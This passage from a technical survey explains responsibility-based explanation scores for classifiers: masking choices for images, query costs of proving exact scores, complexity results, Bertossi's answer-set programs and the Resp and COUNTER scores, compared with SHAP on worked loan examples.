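Without constraints, outlook scores 1/2 because a strong wind leaves the label at "yes" and a sunny outlook then changes it to "no". The ban on hot, windy days rules out both inputs. Outlook can still change the label if we first set temperature to low and humidity to high, which together keep the label, and then set outlook to sunny. That contingency set has two members, so outlook's score drops to 1/3. This score holds only under the original definition of cause. Both later versions give outlook 0 because high humidity alone changes the label.

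When temperature determines humidity, changing the temperature to low also raises the humidity. The label then stays at "yes" on a rainy day but becomes "no" on a sunny one, which gives temperature a score of 1/2, up from 0. The analyst can no longer change humidity, previously the only counterfactual cause, by itself. If the analyst assumed the two features were independent, the explanation for this region would put all the weight on humidity.

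### What replaces a hidden feature

Hiding a feature means giving it another value, because an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. Analysts choose between several replacements, and *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes what some of them do to a region. Black removes both its colour and its structure. A mean fill gives the whole region the average colour of the ImageNet photographs, a warm grey (RGB 124, 116, 104). A Gaussian blur removes fine detail but keeps much of the region's average colour. The software blurs the whole image before copying the blurred part into the region, so pixels near the region's edge can also pick up colour from outside it.

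The choice of mask affects the scores. Suppose a classifier still labels a photograph as a lemon when the fruit is blurred, but not when it is blacked out. If the fruit is treated as a single region and everything else is fixed, that region scores 0 with the blur and 1 with the black mask. The classifier plausibly relies on the yellow, which mostly survives blurring. Neither score is the true one, so an explanation should name the mask used.

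ReX applies its default masking value of 0 after normalising the data, so 0 does not necessarily mean black. It corresponds to the warm grey above if normalisation subtracts the ImageNet mean from each colour channel, and to black if normalisation only divides the values by 255.

Masked images may also be unlike anything in the training data. Ordinary photographs rarely contain large flat rectangles, so a network trained on them may react to the rectangle as well as to the loss of what it covers. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls the resulting distortion *missingness bias*. In its example, masking unimportant parts of a scan pushes the classifier towards "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows partly masked images that ResNet50 assigns to plausible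 but wrong classes.

If masking healthy tissue changes the label from "tumour" to "healthy", that tissue gets a positive change-based score. The score is correct by definition, but a radiologist could easily conclude that the classifier had detected something suspicious there. The bias can also distort sufficient responsibility. If the classifier labels the tumour "healthy" when it is shown alone on a black background, the sufficient set has to include other tissue, and the tumour's score falls.

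One alternative is *inpainting*, in which a generative model fills the hidden region with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends it because masking and blurring tend to produce unrealistic images. However, a model given most of a bird may fill in the missing wing, and the label would then stay the same even if the classifier relied on the wing. Some networks can skip the hidden parts of an image, with no substitute needed, but that requires control over how the network processes its input.

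Real images can also supply the replacement values, if they are varied enough. Chockler and Halpern imagine a collection of photographs in which the whole cat is always clearly visible. Changing the pixels of the head might not change the label in any of them, because the body is enough for the classifier to answer "cat". The head would then fail the necessity clause in every photograph, although most people would accept it as an explanation.

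Before calculating any sufficient responsibility, the analyst should query the fully masked input. If the classifier gives it the label being explained, as with the blank scan labelled "no tumour", the explanation is empty and every feature scores 0. No mask avoids this for every label, because a classifier that always returns a label also returns one for a fully masked input. In a study of three audio classifiers on 1,100 clips, *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) compared zeros, the mean and random noise as replacements for the hidden sound. When all the sound was hidden, each replacement produced its own pattern of classes. An analyst who gets an empty explanation can therefore try a different mask, but should report the change because the scores depend on the mask.

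### What each method requires

The table is for users who already have an input to explain. ReX, LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP need many queries, while the gradient and layer methods need fewer queries but more access to the model's internals.

| Method | What it needs from the classifier | What the analyst supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact responsibility | label | changeable features, their alternative values, any constraints |
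| Resp score | label | the same, plus a population distribution |
| ReX | top label; confidence optional | masking value, number of iterations, any limit on the search |
| LIME for images | output, normally the confidence | division of the image into regions, replacement value |
| RISE | output, normally the confidence | random masks, replacement value |
| KernelSHAP | output, normally the confidence | features or regions, replacement value |
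| Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP | output and gradient | baseline input |
| Grad-CAM | gradient and final convolutional layer | label to explain |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | all layers | rules for passing relevance back through them |

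## Computing an exact score by queries, and what queries can prove

Once an analyst has decided which features may change and to what values, the number of queries needed to compute an exact responsibility score depends mostly on the score itself. One altered input can prove that a feature scores 1, but proving a score of 0 can take more queries than anyone could run.

### Exhaustive search

For two-valued features, the direct method works through the possible changes in order of size:

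1. Query the original input and record its label.
2. Change each feature on its own and query the result. A feature whose change alone changes the label scores 1.
3. Change each pair of features. If a pair changes the label but one of its members alone does not, the other member scores 1/2, unless it already has a score.
4. Go on to sets of three, four and so on. If a set of m features changes the label, but the same set without feature i does not, then i scores 1/m, unless it already has a score.
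5. Stop when every feature has a score, or when no remaining set could give one to the features that lack it. Those features score 0.

Because small sets come before large ones, the first score a feature receives is its exact score. The other features in the set that produced this score form a smallest contingency set. Analysts should record that set with the score so that others can check the result.

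The loan rule from the worked example is output = x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)), and the applicant (0, 0, 1, 0) has a steady job but no account, no guarantor and too much debt. The whole search takes 13 queries:

| Query | Features changed | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | x1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | x2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | x3 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 5 | x4 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |
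| 6 | x1, x2 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 7 | x1, x3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 8 | x1, x4 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| 9 | x2, x3 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 10 | x2, x4 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| 11 | x3, x4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| 12 | x2, x3, x4 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 |
| 13 | x1, x2, x4 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |

No single change alters the label, so no feature scores 1. Changing the pair {x1, x2} or {x1, x4} does alter it, so after eleven answers x1, x2 and x4 each score 1/2, and only x3 lacks a score. A contingency set for x3 must leave the label unchanged, and {x2, x4} is the only pair without x3 that does. Query 12 adds x3 to that pair, and the label stays at 0. The only larger candidate is {x1, x2, x4}, but query 13 shows that changing those three features already alters the label. So x3 scores 0, and the analyst can skip the other three of the 16 possible inputs.

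Under Halpern's 2015 definition, where a cause is a minimal flipping set, the search ends one query earlier. Every set of three or more features except {x2, x3, x4} contains one of the two flipping pairs, so it cannot be minimal.

Chockler and colleagues note that the same approach gives exact sufficient responsibility for an image by checking every subset of its pixels against the definition. Even a 10 by 10 pixel icon has about 1.3 × 10^30 subsets, so ReX only approximates the scores.

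### Two queries prove a minimum score

Suppose an expert tells the applicant's lawyer that the missing guarantor has a responsibility of at least 1/2. The lawyer can check this with two queries, without repeating the search. He first adds an account to the record, which makes it (1, 0, 1, 0), and the classifier still refuses the loan. He then adds a guarantor, which makes it (1, 1, 1, 0), and the classifier grants the loan. These two results show that {x1} is a contingency set for x2, so the responsibility of x2 is at least 1/2.

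The same check works for any feature i with a contingency set Γ of size k, however many features the record has. If changing Γ alone keeps the original label and changing Γ and i together gives a different one, these two queries prove that i has a score of at least 1/(1+k). The pair of inputs is a *certificate*, meaning evidence that lets a third party check a claim without repeating the search. The lawyer still has to run the two inputs himself or trust whoever ran them, because anyone could make up the labels.

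Under the 2015 definition a certificate is longer, since it must also show that the flipping set is minimal. For a set of m features, this takes 2^m − 1 altered inputs, or three for a pair and seven for a triple. For the applicant (0, 0, 1, 1), the missing guarantor scores 1/3 under the original definition and 0 under the 2015 one. Two answers are enough to prove a score of at least 1/3 under the original definition, but a further query that changes only the account shows that the set of three is not minimal.

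### Ruling out a higher score

An upper limit on a score is much harder to prove because the analyst must rule out every smaller contingency set. Suppose a record has 100 two-valued features and the analyst wants to show that none scores 1/3 or more. This is true exactly when changing any set of one, two or three features leaves the label the same, because each member of a smallest set that flipped it would score at least 1/3. There are 100 single features, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so the proof takes 166,750 queries besides the one on the original record.

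No choice of queries can reduce that number. Suppose the analyst has tried every set except the triple of features 3, 41 and 87, and has always got the original label. These answers fit a classifier that also keeps the label for the triple, but they equally fit one that changes it and is otherwise identical. In the second classifier, each of the three features has a score of 1/3. The analyst can tell which classifier produced the answers only by querying the triple.

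At 100 queries a second, the 166,750 queries take about 28 minutes. Adding all the sets of four raises the total to 4,087,975 queries, which take more than 11 hours.

Proving the score of one feature takes fewer queries. For each candidate contingency set, the analyst must show either that the candidate changes the label by itself, or that the candidate together with the feature keeps it. One well-chosen answer is enough for each candidate, but no answer covers two candidates. To prove a score of exactly 1/(1+k), where k is at least 1, the analyst therefore needs one answer for every candidate with fewer than k members, plus the two answers of the certificate. With 100 two-valued features, the original definition of cause and no other knowledge of the classifier, the smallest possible proofs have these sizes:

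| Exact score of one feature | Altered inputs needed to prove it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 102 |
| 1/4 | 4,953 |
| 1/5 | 161,802 |
| 0 | 2^99, about 6.3 × 10^29 |

These are the costs for someone who already knows which inputs to query. An analyst who is still searching will usually need more.

Proving a score of zero takes by far the most queries, but zero is the score a bank would most like to report for an applicant's sex or ethnicity. In practice the search has to stop early. Bertossi, for example, describes limiting contingency sets to two members, and notes that this loses none of the best explanations as long as they fall within the limit. A feature for which this limited search finds no contingency set could still score 1/4, so the analyst should report "at most 1/4" rather than 0.

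Random sampling does not solve the problem, because a responsibility score depends on whether even one triple changes the label. A modest sample can show that such triples are rare, since 300 randomly chosen triples would miss all of them only about 5% of the time if 1% of all triples changed the label. But if exactly one of the 161,700 triples changes the label, a random sample of 10,000 different triples misses it 94% of the time.

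Checking that a set of features is enough to determine the decision, whatever the other values are, takes a similar number of queries. The bank's claim that it always refuses people without an account covers eight records under the loan rule, but a claim that fixes one feature of a classifier with 20 two-valued features covers 524,288. One granted loan among the records refutes the bank's claim, but proving it by queries requires seeing a refusal for every record.

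### What monotonicity saves

Sometimes an analyst knows in advance that a classifier is monotone in the strict sense, meaning that adding changes to a flipping set never restores the original label. The loan rule is not monotone in this sense, because losing a job can undo other improvements. But if the analyst fixes the job of the applicant (0, 0, 1, 0) at its current value, the three remaining changes can only help her, so the condition holds.

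With a monotone classifier, an analyst can find one minimal flipping set using about one query per feature. The analyst first changes every feature, which must flip the label if changing any set of features does. The analyst then restores the features one at a time, changing a feature again only if restoring it brings back the original label.

For this applicant, changing all three features gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and label 1. Restoring x1 returns the label to 0, so x1 stays changed. Restoring x2 gives (1, 0, 1, 1), which still has label 1, so x2 stays restored. Restoring x4 as well returns the label to 0, so x4 stays changed. After four queries, the analyst has the minimal flipping set {x1, x4}. Restoring x4 before x2 would have given {x1, x2} instead.

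Monotonicity also shortens the proof that such a set is minimal. The analyst only has to show that altering every feature in the set changes the label, and that the label stays the same if any one of them is left unaltered. Every smaller subset must then keep the label too. For a set of 20 features, this takes 21 queries. Without monotonicity, each subset needs its own query, for a total of 1,048,575.

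However, a minimal set need not be the smallest one. Suppose another applicant could get a loan either with a guarantor alone or with both an account and a steady job. If the procedure first returns the guarantor feature to its original value, the label stays changed and the search ends with the account and the job. The analyst learns that each of these scores at least 1/2, but not that the missing guarantor scores 1. Changing each feature on its own would have revealed this, but larger sets can be much harder to find.

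An extreme case is a classifier with 20 features whose label changes whenever four or more of them change. The label also changes when the three features in one hidden set H change, but not for any other set of three or fewer. The classifier is monotone, because adding any feature to H makes a set of four, which also changes the label. The features in H score 1/3 and all the others score 1/4.

There are 1,140 sets of three features that could be H. Queries that change more or fewer than three features don't help identify H, because their labels don't depend on it. A query that changes exactly three features rules out only that set if the set isn't H. An analyst who knows that H exists may therefore need up to 1,139 queries to identify it, and one who doesn't know needs all 1,140 to show that it doesn't exist. The restoring procedure takes 21 queries, but it finds H only if all three features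 in H are among the last four restored. In a random order, that happens in about one in 285 runs.

Other monotone classifiers are much easier. If changing every feature at once keeps the label, that one query proves that every feature scores 0. If changing 50 features together keeps the label, the query rules out all 19,600 triples among them. Monotonicity therefore saves more queries when larger sets of features can be changed without changing the label.

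The analyst has to learn that the classifier is monotone from a source other than queries, perhaps from how the bank built it. Two queries can disprove monotonicity if one set of changes alters the label and a larger set containing those changes does not. Confirming monotonicity can require querying nearly every possible input, because a single unqueried input could violate it.

### How hard the calculation is

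Query counts measure how many answers the analyst needs. Computational complexity measures how much work a computer must do, given a full description of the classifier, and how fast that work grows with the size of the problem. Complexity results describe the worst case, so a hard problem can still have many easy instances. The analyst can find the features that score 1 by trying each change once.

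*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a feature scores above some threshold is in NP under the original definition, because the two altered inputs of a certificate prove a "yes". A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

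Bertossi calls responsibility scores of this kind, which don't use probabilities, *x-Resp* scores. He proves that for some classifiers that run quickly, deciding whether a feature's x-Resp score is above a threshold is NP-complete. The proof turns a yes-or-no question about a database into a classifier. Each entry in the database becomes a feature that is present or absent, and the label is the answer to the question.

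A small database from a later paper by Bertossi illustrates this. We can read its eight entries as flags on the accounts a, b, c and d, and payments from c to b, from a to d, from b to a and from e to f. The question is whether any flagged account has paid another. The answer is yes, because the first three payments qualify. To change the answer to no, we must delete, for each of these three, either the payment itself or the flag on one of its two accounts.

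Deleting the flags on a and b does this, so each of those flags scores 1/2. The payment from b to a scores 1/3 because deleting it leaves two other links with no account in common, and breaking them takes two more deletions. The payment from e to f scores 0 because neither account has a flag. This is easy to do by hand with eight entries, but for some questions about large databases nobody knows a fast way to find the fewest deletions.

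These classifiers are monotone because deleting entries never turns a "no" into a "yes". Monotonicity does not make exact scores easy to calculate or the smallest flipping set easy to find by queries.

In Bertossi's theorem, the size of the problem is the size of the record plus that of the whole population of possible records. With n two-valued features, that population has 2^n members, so even exhaustive search is fast relative to that size. The result makes more sense as a statement about the number of features, which corresponds to the number of entries in the database. Bertossi left open which kinds of classifier allow x-Resp to be calculated quickly.

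Chockler and colleagues prove two results about sufficient responsibility, assuming that each pixel is either visible or replaced by a fixed masking value and that a computer can quickly determine whether any masked image keeps the label. One is that checking whether a given set of pixels is a minimal sufficient set is *co-NP-complete*. For a problem in co-NP, every "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. Here the proof shows either that the set itself loses the label or that some smaller part of it keeps the label. There is no known short proof of a "yes" answer that works for every classifier.

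The argument starts from any logical formula and builds a classifier with one pixel for each variable, where a visible pixel means "true". The classifier keeps the label if either the formula is true or all the pixels are visible, but not both. If the formula can never be true, the full image is the only sufficient set, so it is minimal. If the formula can be true, the full image is not a minimal sufficient set, because either fewer pixels are enough or the full image is not. We could therefore use a fast test for minimality to quickly determine whether any given formula can be true, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

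A set with one pixel is easy to check. We test whether the pixel is sufficient and query the fully masked image, because the empty set is a smaller subset. Chockler and colleagues say that only sufficiency needs testing, on the grounds that a one-pixel set has no smaller subsets.

The second result is that computing sufficient responsibility is complete for the class *FP^NP[log n]*. This class contains problems that a fast program could solve with an imaginary solver for NP problems, using a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. For an image of 1,000 pixels, the program could use the solver to check whether any sufficient set has at most 500 pixels, then keep halving the range. About ten queries would give the size of the smallest sufficient set.

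The published proof is only a sketch. This search finds the highest score of any pixel, but it doesn't give the score of a pixel outside the smallest sets. Scoring such a pixel would require finding a minimal sufficient set that contains it, and proving that a set is minimal is itself the co-NP-complete problem.

Questions to the imaginary solver are separate from queries to the classifier, and a problem can require many queries but little computation, or the reverse. For the classifier with the hidden set H, an analyst limited to queries may need 1,139 answers, however powerful their computer is, but anyone who can read the formula sees H immediately. An analyst with the complete code of a classifier built from a large database needs no queries, but the calculation may take far too long, even with solvers designed for open models. The limits on queries are more certain than the limits on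 computation because they do not depend on the unproven belief that NP-complete problems have no fast solution.

### Answer-set programs

An analyst can write rules that define an altered input and leave the search to a solver, instead of coding the search step by step. In *answer-set programming*, the solver returns *stable models*, which are sets of facts that satisfy all the rules and contain only facts the rules support. Bertossi designed programs in which each stable model describes a way of altering the input until its label changes.

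The program begins with the original record and a list of allowed values for each feature. While the classifier gives the record its original label, a rule changes the value of one feature. When the label changes, another rule marks the record as finished. A further rule forbids returning to the original record, and the last rules list every feature whose final value differs from its original value.

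Bertossi runs the program on a classifier with three two-valued features, F1, F2 and F3, and the input (0, 1, 1), which has label 1. The solver, DLV-Complex, returns three models. One changes only F2, another changes F2 and F3, and the third changes F1 and F2. An extra rule counts the changes in each model, giving 1, 2 and 2.

Bertossi adds *weak constraints* to keep only the best explanations. The solver may break these rules, but it must break as few as possible. Each changed feature breaks one, so the solver keeps only the model that changes only F2. The score is 1 divided by the number of changes, so F2 scores 1. In general, this method finds the highest score of any feature and all the features that have that score.

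Lower scores are harder to determine. Bertossi suggests finding them by removing the weak constraints and querying the program for the counts that occur in its models. In this example, F1 and F3 score 0 under every version of the definition. F3 still appears in a model with two changes, which suggests a score of 1/2, but {F2, F3} is not a minimal flipping set because F2 changes the label by itself.

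The program therefore needs another rule to test for minimality. Bertossi mentions removing a member of the contingency set and checking the label. If the classifier is not monotone, removing one member at a time can miss a smaller set that flips the label, so a reliable test has to try every subset.

x-Resp has two definitions, so the analyst must also check which one a program uses. Bertossi's *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* defines it by minimal flipping sets, which matches Halpern's 2015 version of cause. Bertossi and Reyes define it by smallest contingency sets, as in the original version. The highest score is the same under both, because it depends only on the size of the smallest flipping set. Lower scores can differ, as the guarantor's does for the applicant (0, 0, 1, 1).

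An analyst who knows the classifier's rules can write them directly into the program. Bertossi does this for the tree that decides whether a day is fit for tennis. Three rules describe the days that get "yes", and a fourth gives "no" to all the others. For a sunny day with normal humidity and weak wind, the solver finds two ways to reach "no": raising the humidity, or changing the outlook to rain and the wind to strong. Both sets of changes are minimal, so humidity scores 1 and outlook and wind score 1/2 each. Adding a line that bans rain with strong wind removes the second way, and outlook and wind then score 0.

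The copy of the classifier written into the program may not be exact. Bertossi and Reyes use a solver that works with whole numbers, so they enter the probabilities of their naive Bayes classifier as rounded percentages. For example, 6/9 becomes 67. If the products for "yes" and "no" are nearly equal, rounding could change which is larger. The scores would then explain the rounded copy and not the original classifier, so the analyst should compare the labels the two assign.

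A black-box classifier has to stay outside the program. In Bertossi's version for the newer solver DLV2, one rule replaces the description of the tree and calls a Python function that returns the label for any combination of values. In a real application, this function could send the record to a bank's server. As written, the rule covers every combination of allowed values. There are 12 in the tennis example, but 20 two-valued features would give more than a million. With the program, the analyst doesn't have to code the search, but the number of queries stays the same.

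Bertossi accepts that considering every combination may be impractical, and suggests using a sample of records, possibly already labeled. Under the original definition, this can make scores too low but never too high. Any contingency set found in the sample is real, but the sample may lack the records that would reveal a smaller one. Under the minimal-flipping-set definition, scores can also be too high, because a set can look minimal when the sample is missing a smaller one that changes the label.

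The main advantage of these programs is that an analyst can ask further questions without writing a new search. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals and Explanations* (Bertossi, 2021) describes two kinds. A *brave* question is about what is true in at least one model, such as whether some smallest set of changes includes both the city and the salary. A *cautious* question is about what is true in every model, and can identify features that must change whatever else does. In the example with three features, F2 changes in all three models, so under these rules an altered input gets the other label only if F2 changes. The same program can also call two classifiers and compare their labels and altered inputs, which would let a bank check whether replacing its model has changed the reasons for a refusal.

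## The Resp score for features with many values

A feature's responsibility depends on whether at least one new value changes the label. A two-valued feature has only one new value to try, but a feature such as age or place of birth has many, and a single unusual value can be enough to give it a score of 1.

John's age scored 1 because the classifier would grant him the loan at 25. Bertossi points out that the classifier might refuse him at every other age, and his age would still score 1. Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) describe a more extreme case in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*. A bank refuses Alice a loan. A clerk searches millions of past customers and finds one, born in Luxembourg, who matched her in everything except birthplace and got the loan. Alice's birthplace is therefore a counterfactual cause of the refusal, with responsibility 1, but it is a poor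 explanation because the bank refused nearly everyone else who differed from her only in birthplace.

### COUNTER and Resp

Bertossi and colleagues weight each new value by how common it is. The weights come from a *population distribution*, the analyst's assumption about how often each possible input occurs.

Take a classifier C, an input e and a feature F. In this section, C is 1 for the label that needs explaining, here a refusal, and 0 for a grant. The COUNTER score is

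COUNTER(e, F) = C(e) − E[C(e′)],

where e′ is a random input that agrees with e on every feature except F, and E stands for the average over the population distribution. Since C(e) is 1, the score is the probability that a randomly drawn value of F changes the label. If one person in 10,000 was born in Luxembourg and no other birthplace helps Alice, her birthplace has a COUNTER score of 0.0001.

When no single change alters the label, COUNTER is 0 for every feature. The Resp score deals with this by adding contingency sets. Let Γ be a set of other features, w a list of new values for them, and e[Γ := w] the altered input. If that input still has label 1, the contingency gives F a local score of

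Resp(e, F, Γ, w) = (1 − E[C(e″)]) / (1 + |Γ|),

where e″ is a random input that agrees with e[Γ := w] on everything except F. The search for F's overall score runs as follows:

1. Query the input with each other value of F and add up the probabilities of the values that change the label. If the total is above 0, it is the Resp score and the search ends.
2. Otherwise, change one other feature to each of its other values in turn, and discard any change that alters the label by itself. For each change that remains, repeat step 1 and halve the total. If any result is above 0, the largest is the Resp score.
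3. Otherwise, change two other features at once and divide by 3, then three features and divide by 4, and so on. If no contingency gives a total above 0, the score is 0.

The numerator is a probability, so Resp is never higher than plain responsibility. Bertossi (2023) notes in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* that two counterfactual causes can now have different scores, because one may change the label for more of its values than the other.

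### A worked loan example

Suppose a bank looks only at income and at whether the applicant has defaulted on a debt. Incomes are low, middle or high with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probability of a past default is 0.6 and that of a clean record 0.4, whatever the income. The classifier gives these labels:

| Income | Past default | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Low | refused | refused |
| Middle | refused | granted |
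| High | granted | granted |

The applicant has a low income and a past default. If the default is unchanged, the applicant gets the loan only with a high income, so income has a COUNTER score of 0.2. Because this score is above 0, it is also income's Resp score.

Clearing the default does not get the loan for someone with a low income, so the default has a COUNTER score of 0 and needs a contingency. The contingency cannot change the income to high, because that alone gets the loan. It can change the income to middle, which keeps the refusal. A clean record, which has probability 0.4, then gets the loan, so the default scores 0.4/2 = 0.2. Plain responsibility would be 1 for income and 1/2 for the default, but their Resp scores are equal because few people have high incomes.

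Halpern's 2015 definition of cause would give the default a score of 0, because changing income alone can change the label. This seems too strict when features have many values. An applicant who has no hope of a high income could still get the loan with a middle income and a clean record, so she would want to know that the default matters.

### Whether to count the applicant's own value

The average in COUNTER includes the applicant's own value, which lowers the score when that value is common. Suppose a classifier refuses everyone born in one region and lends to everyone else. Birthplace completely determines the decision, but it scores 0.1 for each refused applicant if 90% of the population was born in that region, and 0.9 if 10% was.

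When all features have two values, a feature whose smallest contingency set has k members has a Resp score of 1/(1+k) multiplied by the probability of its other value, so Resp does not reduce to plain responsibility.

*Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2021) adds the condition that the new value must differ from the old one, although its formula still averages over every value. Averaging only over the other values, as the condition literally requires, gives birthplace a score of 1 in both populations and makes the score of a two-valued feature equal to its plain responsibility. In the loan example, income then scores 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the default scores 1/2, so the default ranks first. A report of Resp scores should therefore state whether the average includes the current value. The figures below include it, as the 2020 definition does.

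### How a rare value can hold a score near zero

The search for a Resp score stops at the smallest contingency size that gives a positive score, even if a larger contingency would give a higher one. This happens in the loan example. If the applicant's record is changed to show no default, she still doesn't get the loan, but she would if her income were also changed to middle or high. Those two income values have a total probability of 0.5, so the local score for income is 0.25. The official score is only 0.2, because the search stops at the empty contingency.

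The gap can be much wider. If high incomes have probability 0.001 and middle incomes 0.499, income's Resp score falls to 0.001, although the contingency still gives 0.25. The default stays at 0.2 and now ranks far above income. If the analyst omits high incomes from the possible values, income's score rises to about 0.25 and income ranks first. So although a rare value such as Luxembourg can no longer raise a feature's score to 1, it can now keep the score close to 0.

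One remedy is to report the best local score for each contingency size. For income, the scores are 0.001 with nothing else changed and 0.25 with one other change. The reader can then see that income matters a good deal to an applicant with a clean record.

The same property makes Resp scores harder to certify. An analyst can prove a lower bound on plain responsibility with two queries, but for Resp two queries are enough only if the contingency set is empty. Otherwise, the analyst must also rule out every smaller contingency set, since one of them might give a positive score close to 0.

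### Choosing the population distribution

Nobody knows the exact probability of each possible applicant, so the analyst has to build a distribution from data. Bertossi and colleagues consider two simple distributions.

The *product distribution* treats the features as independent. The analyst counts how often each value of each feature occurs in the data and multiplies these frequencies to get the probability of a whole record. Because the distribution ignores correlations, it gives a positive probability to every combination of values that each occur in the data, including impossible combinations. COUNTER takes little computation under this distribution, since it needs only the frequencies of one feature's values and one classifier query per value. With 30 features of ten values each, the COUNTER scores take 270 altered inputs. Trying every one-feature contingency takes up to 35,235 more.

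The *empirical distribution* gives each record in the dataset a probability equal to its frequency, and all other records probability 0. This keeps the correlations, but it makes Resp almost useless, because a new applicant can get a positive COUNTER score only if the dataset contains someone who differs from her in exactly one feature. In practice, a dataset would rarely contain as many near-copies of an applicant as the clerk found of Alice.

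Bertossi and colleagues prove a limit on this luck. Let the dataset have N records and let feature j have |D_j| possible values. For a randomly chosen input, the probability that any feature has a positive local score with a contingency set of at most c features is no more than

N × (1 + Σ|D_j|)^(c+1) / Π|D_j|,

where Σ adds up the numbers of values and Π multiplies them. Their example has 10,000 records and 30 features with ten values each. For c = 8, the formula gives 301^9 × 10^−26, or about 2 in 10,000, although the paper prints 2 in 100,000. The slip doesn't affect the argument, because the formula is a generous upper limit. Counting directly, no more than about 6 in 100 billion possible records lie within nine changes of anyone in such a dataset.

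In the proof, the new applicant is drawn uniformly at random from all possible records. Real applicants resemble one another, so they are more likely to have a near-copy in the data, but the theorem doesn't give a probability for them. In any case, a contingency set of eight features would limit the score to 1/9.

Constraints are a compromise. In *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, Bertossi (2020) suggests giving probability 0 to impossible combinations, such as a person aged 20 or under with an overdraft above $50 million, and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. Constraints can move Resp and plain responsibility in opposite directions. Suppose that in the loan example nobody with a high income has ever defaulted. Changing income alone then cannot change the applicant's label, so income's plain responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2. But its Resp score rises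 from 0.2 to 0.25, because the search now goes on to the contingency in which the applicant has a clean record.

Even a sensible distribution is an estimate. In the loan example, income's score equals the probability of a high income, and the default's score is half the probability of a clean record. If the probability of a high income could be from 0.15 to 0.25 and that of a clean record from 0.35 to 0.45, either feature could rank first. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) addresses the same problem for SHAP by calculating each feature's highest and lowest scores over a region of possible distributions. An analyst could report Resp scores as ranges too. Access to the model's internals would not remove the uncertainty, because the distribution describes the applicants, not the classifier.

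### Sampling continuous features

An income in dollars or the amount of a card payment has too many values to try them all. An analyst can instead draw random values from the distribution and use the share that changes the label as an estimate of the probability in the numerator. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard limit on the error of an average, says how many draws are enough. For an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the number is

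m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this gives 738 draws for one feature with one fixed contingency, however many values the feature has. For the estimates for 30 features to all be within 0.05 at once, the analyst needs about 1,420 draws per feature. Searching over contingencies adds further error, since the largest of many estimates is likely to be too high by chance.

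Rare values take more draws to find. If each draw has a 0.001 probability of changing the label, the analyst must draw about 3,000 values to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. With 738 draws, the chance of seeing none is about 48%.

Missing a rare value makes little difference to COUNTER, where the estimate is 0 and the true score is 0.001, but it can change the Resp estimate a great deal. In the loan example with rare high incomes, an analyst who never draws a high income will conclude that income alone can't change the label. The analyst then searches contingencies and gets a score of about 0.25. So estimating every average to within 0.05 does not guarantee a Resp score accurate to within 0.05.

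Bertossi and colleagues avoid sampling by dividing each continuous feature into buckets. In one of their experiments, each bucket holds about the same number of records, and their mean value represents the whole bucket. This makes the search finite, but it can miss a label change that happens only at some values within a bucket.

### How SHAP differs

SHAP is a much more widely used score that also relies on a population distribution. Lundberg and Lee derived it from the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The calculation reveals an applicant's features one at a time and, after each step, takes the average label among people who share the features revealed so far. Each step can raise or lower this average, which starts at the value for the whole population and ends at the applicant's own label. A feature's contribution is the change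 in the average when that feature is revealed, and its SHAP score is the mean of its contributions over all possible orders.

In the loan example, the bank refuses 68% of the population. It refuses everyone with a low income and 80% of those with a past default. If income comes first, it contributes 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 and the default then adds nothing. If the default comes first, it contributes 0.8 − 0.68 = 0.12 and income adds 0.2. Averaging the two orders gives these scores:

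| Feature | Plain responsibility | Resp | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Past default | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The SHAP scores add up to 0.32, the difference between this applicant's label and the average label. They always add up to this difference, so each SHAP score is a share of it, unlike a Resp score.

SHAP scores can also be negative. For an applicant with a low income and a clean record, the clean record has a SHAP score of −0.09, because people with clean records are refused less often. Its Resp score is 0, because there is no contingency under which changing the clean record to a default would turn the refusal into a grant. The Resp score therefore doesn't show that her clean record counted in her favour, which she may well want to know.

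*Shapley Revisited* (2025) argues that SHAP has a theoretical drawback because it can give a nonzero score to a feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set. The clean record is such a feature, because the low income alone guarantees a refusal. Resp has the same drawback, since the first applicant's default has a Resp score of 0.2 but also belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

Bertossi and colleagues prove a formal link between the two scores. When a feature comes last in the order, all the others are already fixed at the applicant's values, so its contribution equals its COUNTER score. With n features, each comes last in 1/n of the orders, so these orders contribute COUNTER/n to its SHAP score. For income in the loan example, that is 0.2/2 = 0.1 of the total 0.26. The rest comes from orders in which some of the applicant's other features are still unknown, which COUNTER does not include.

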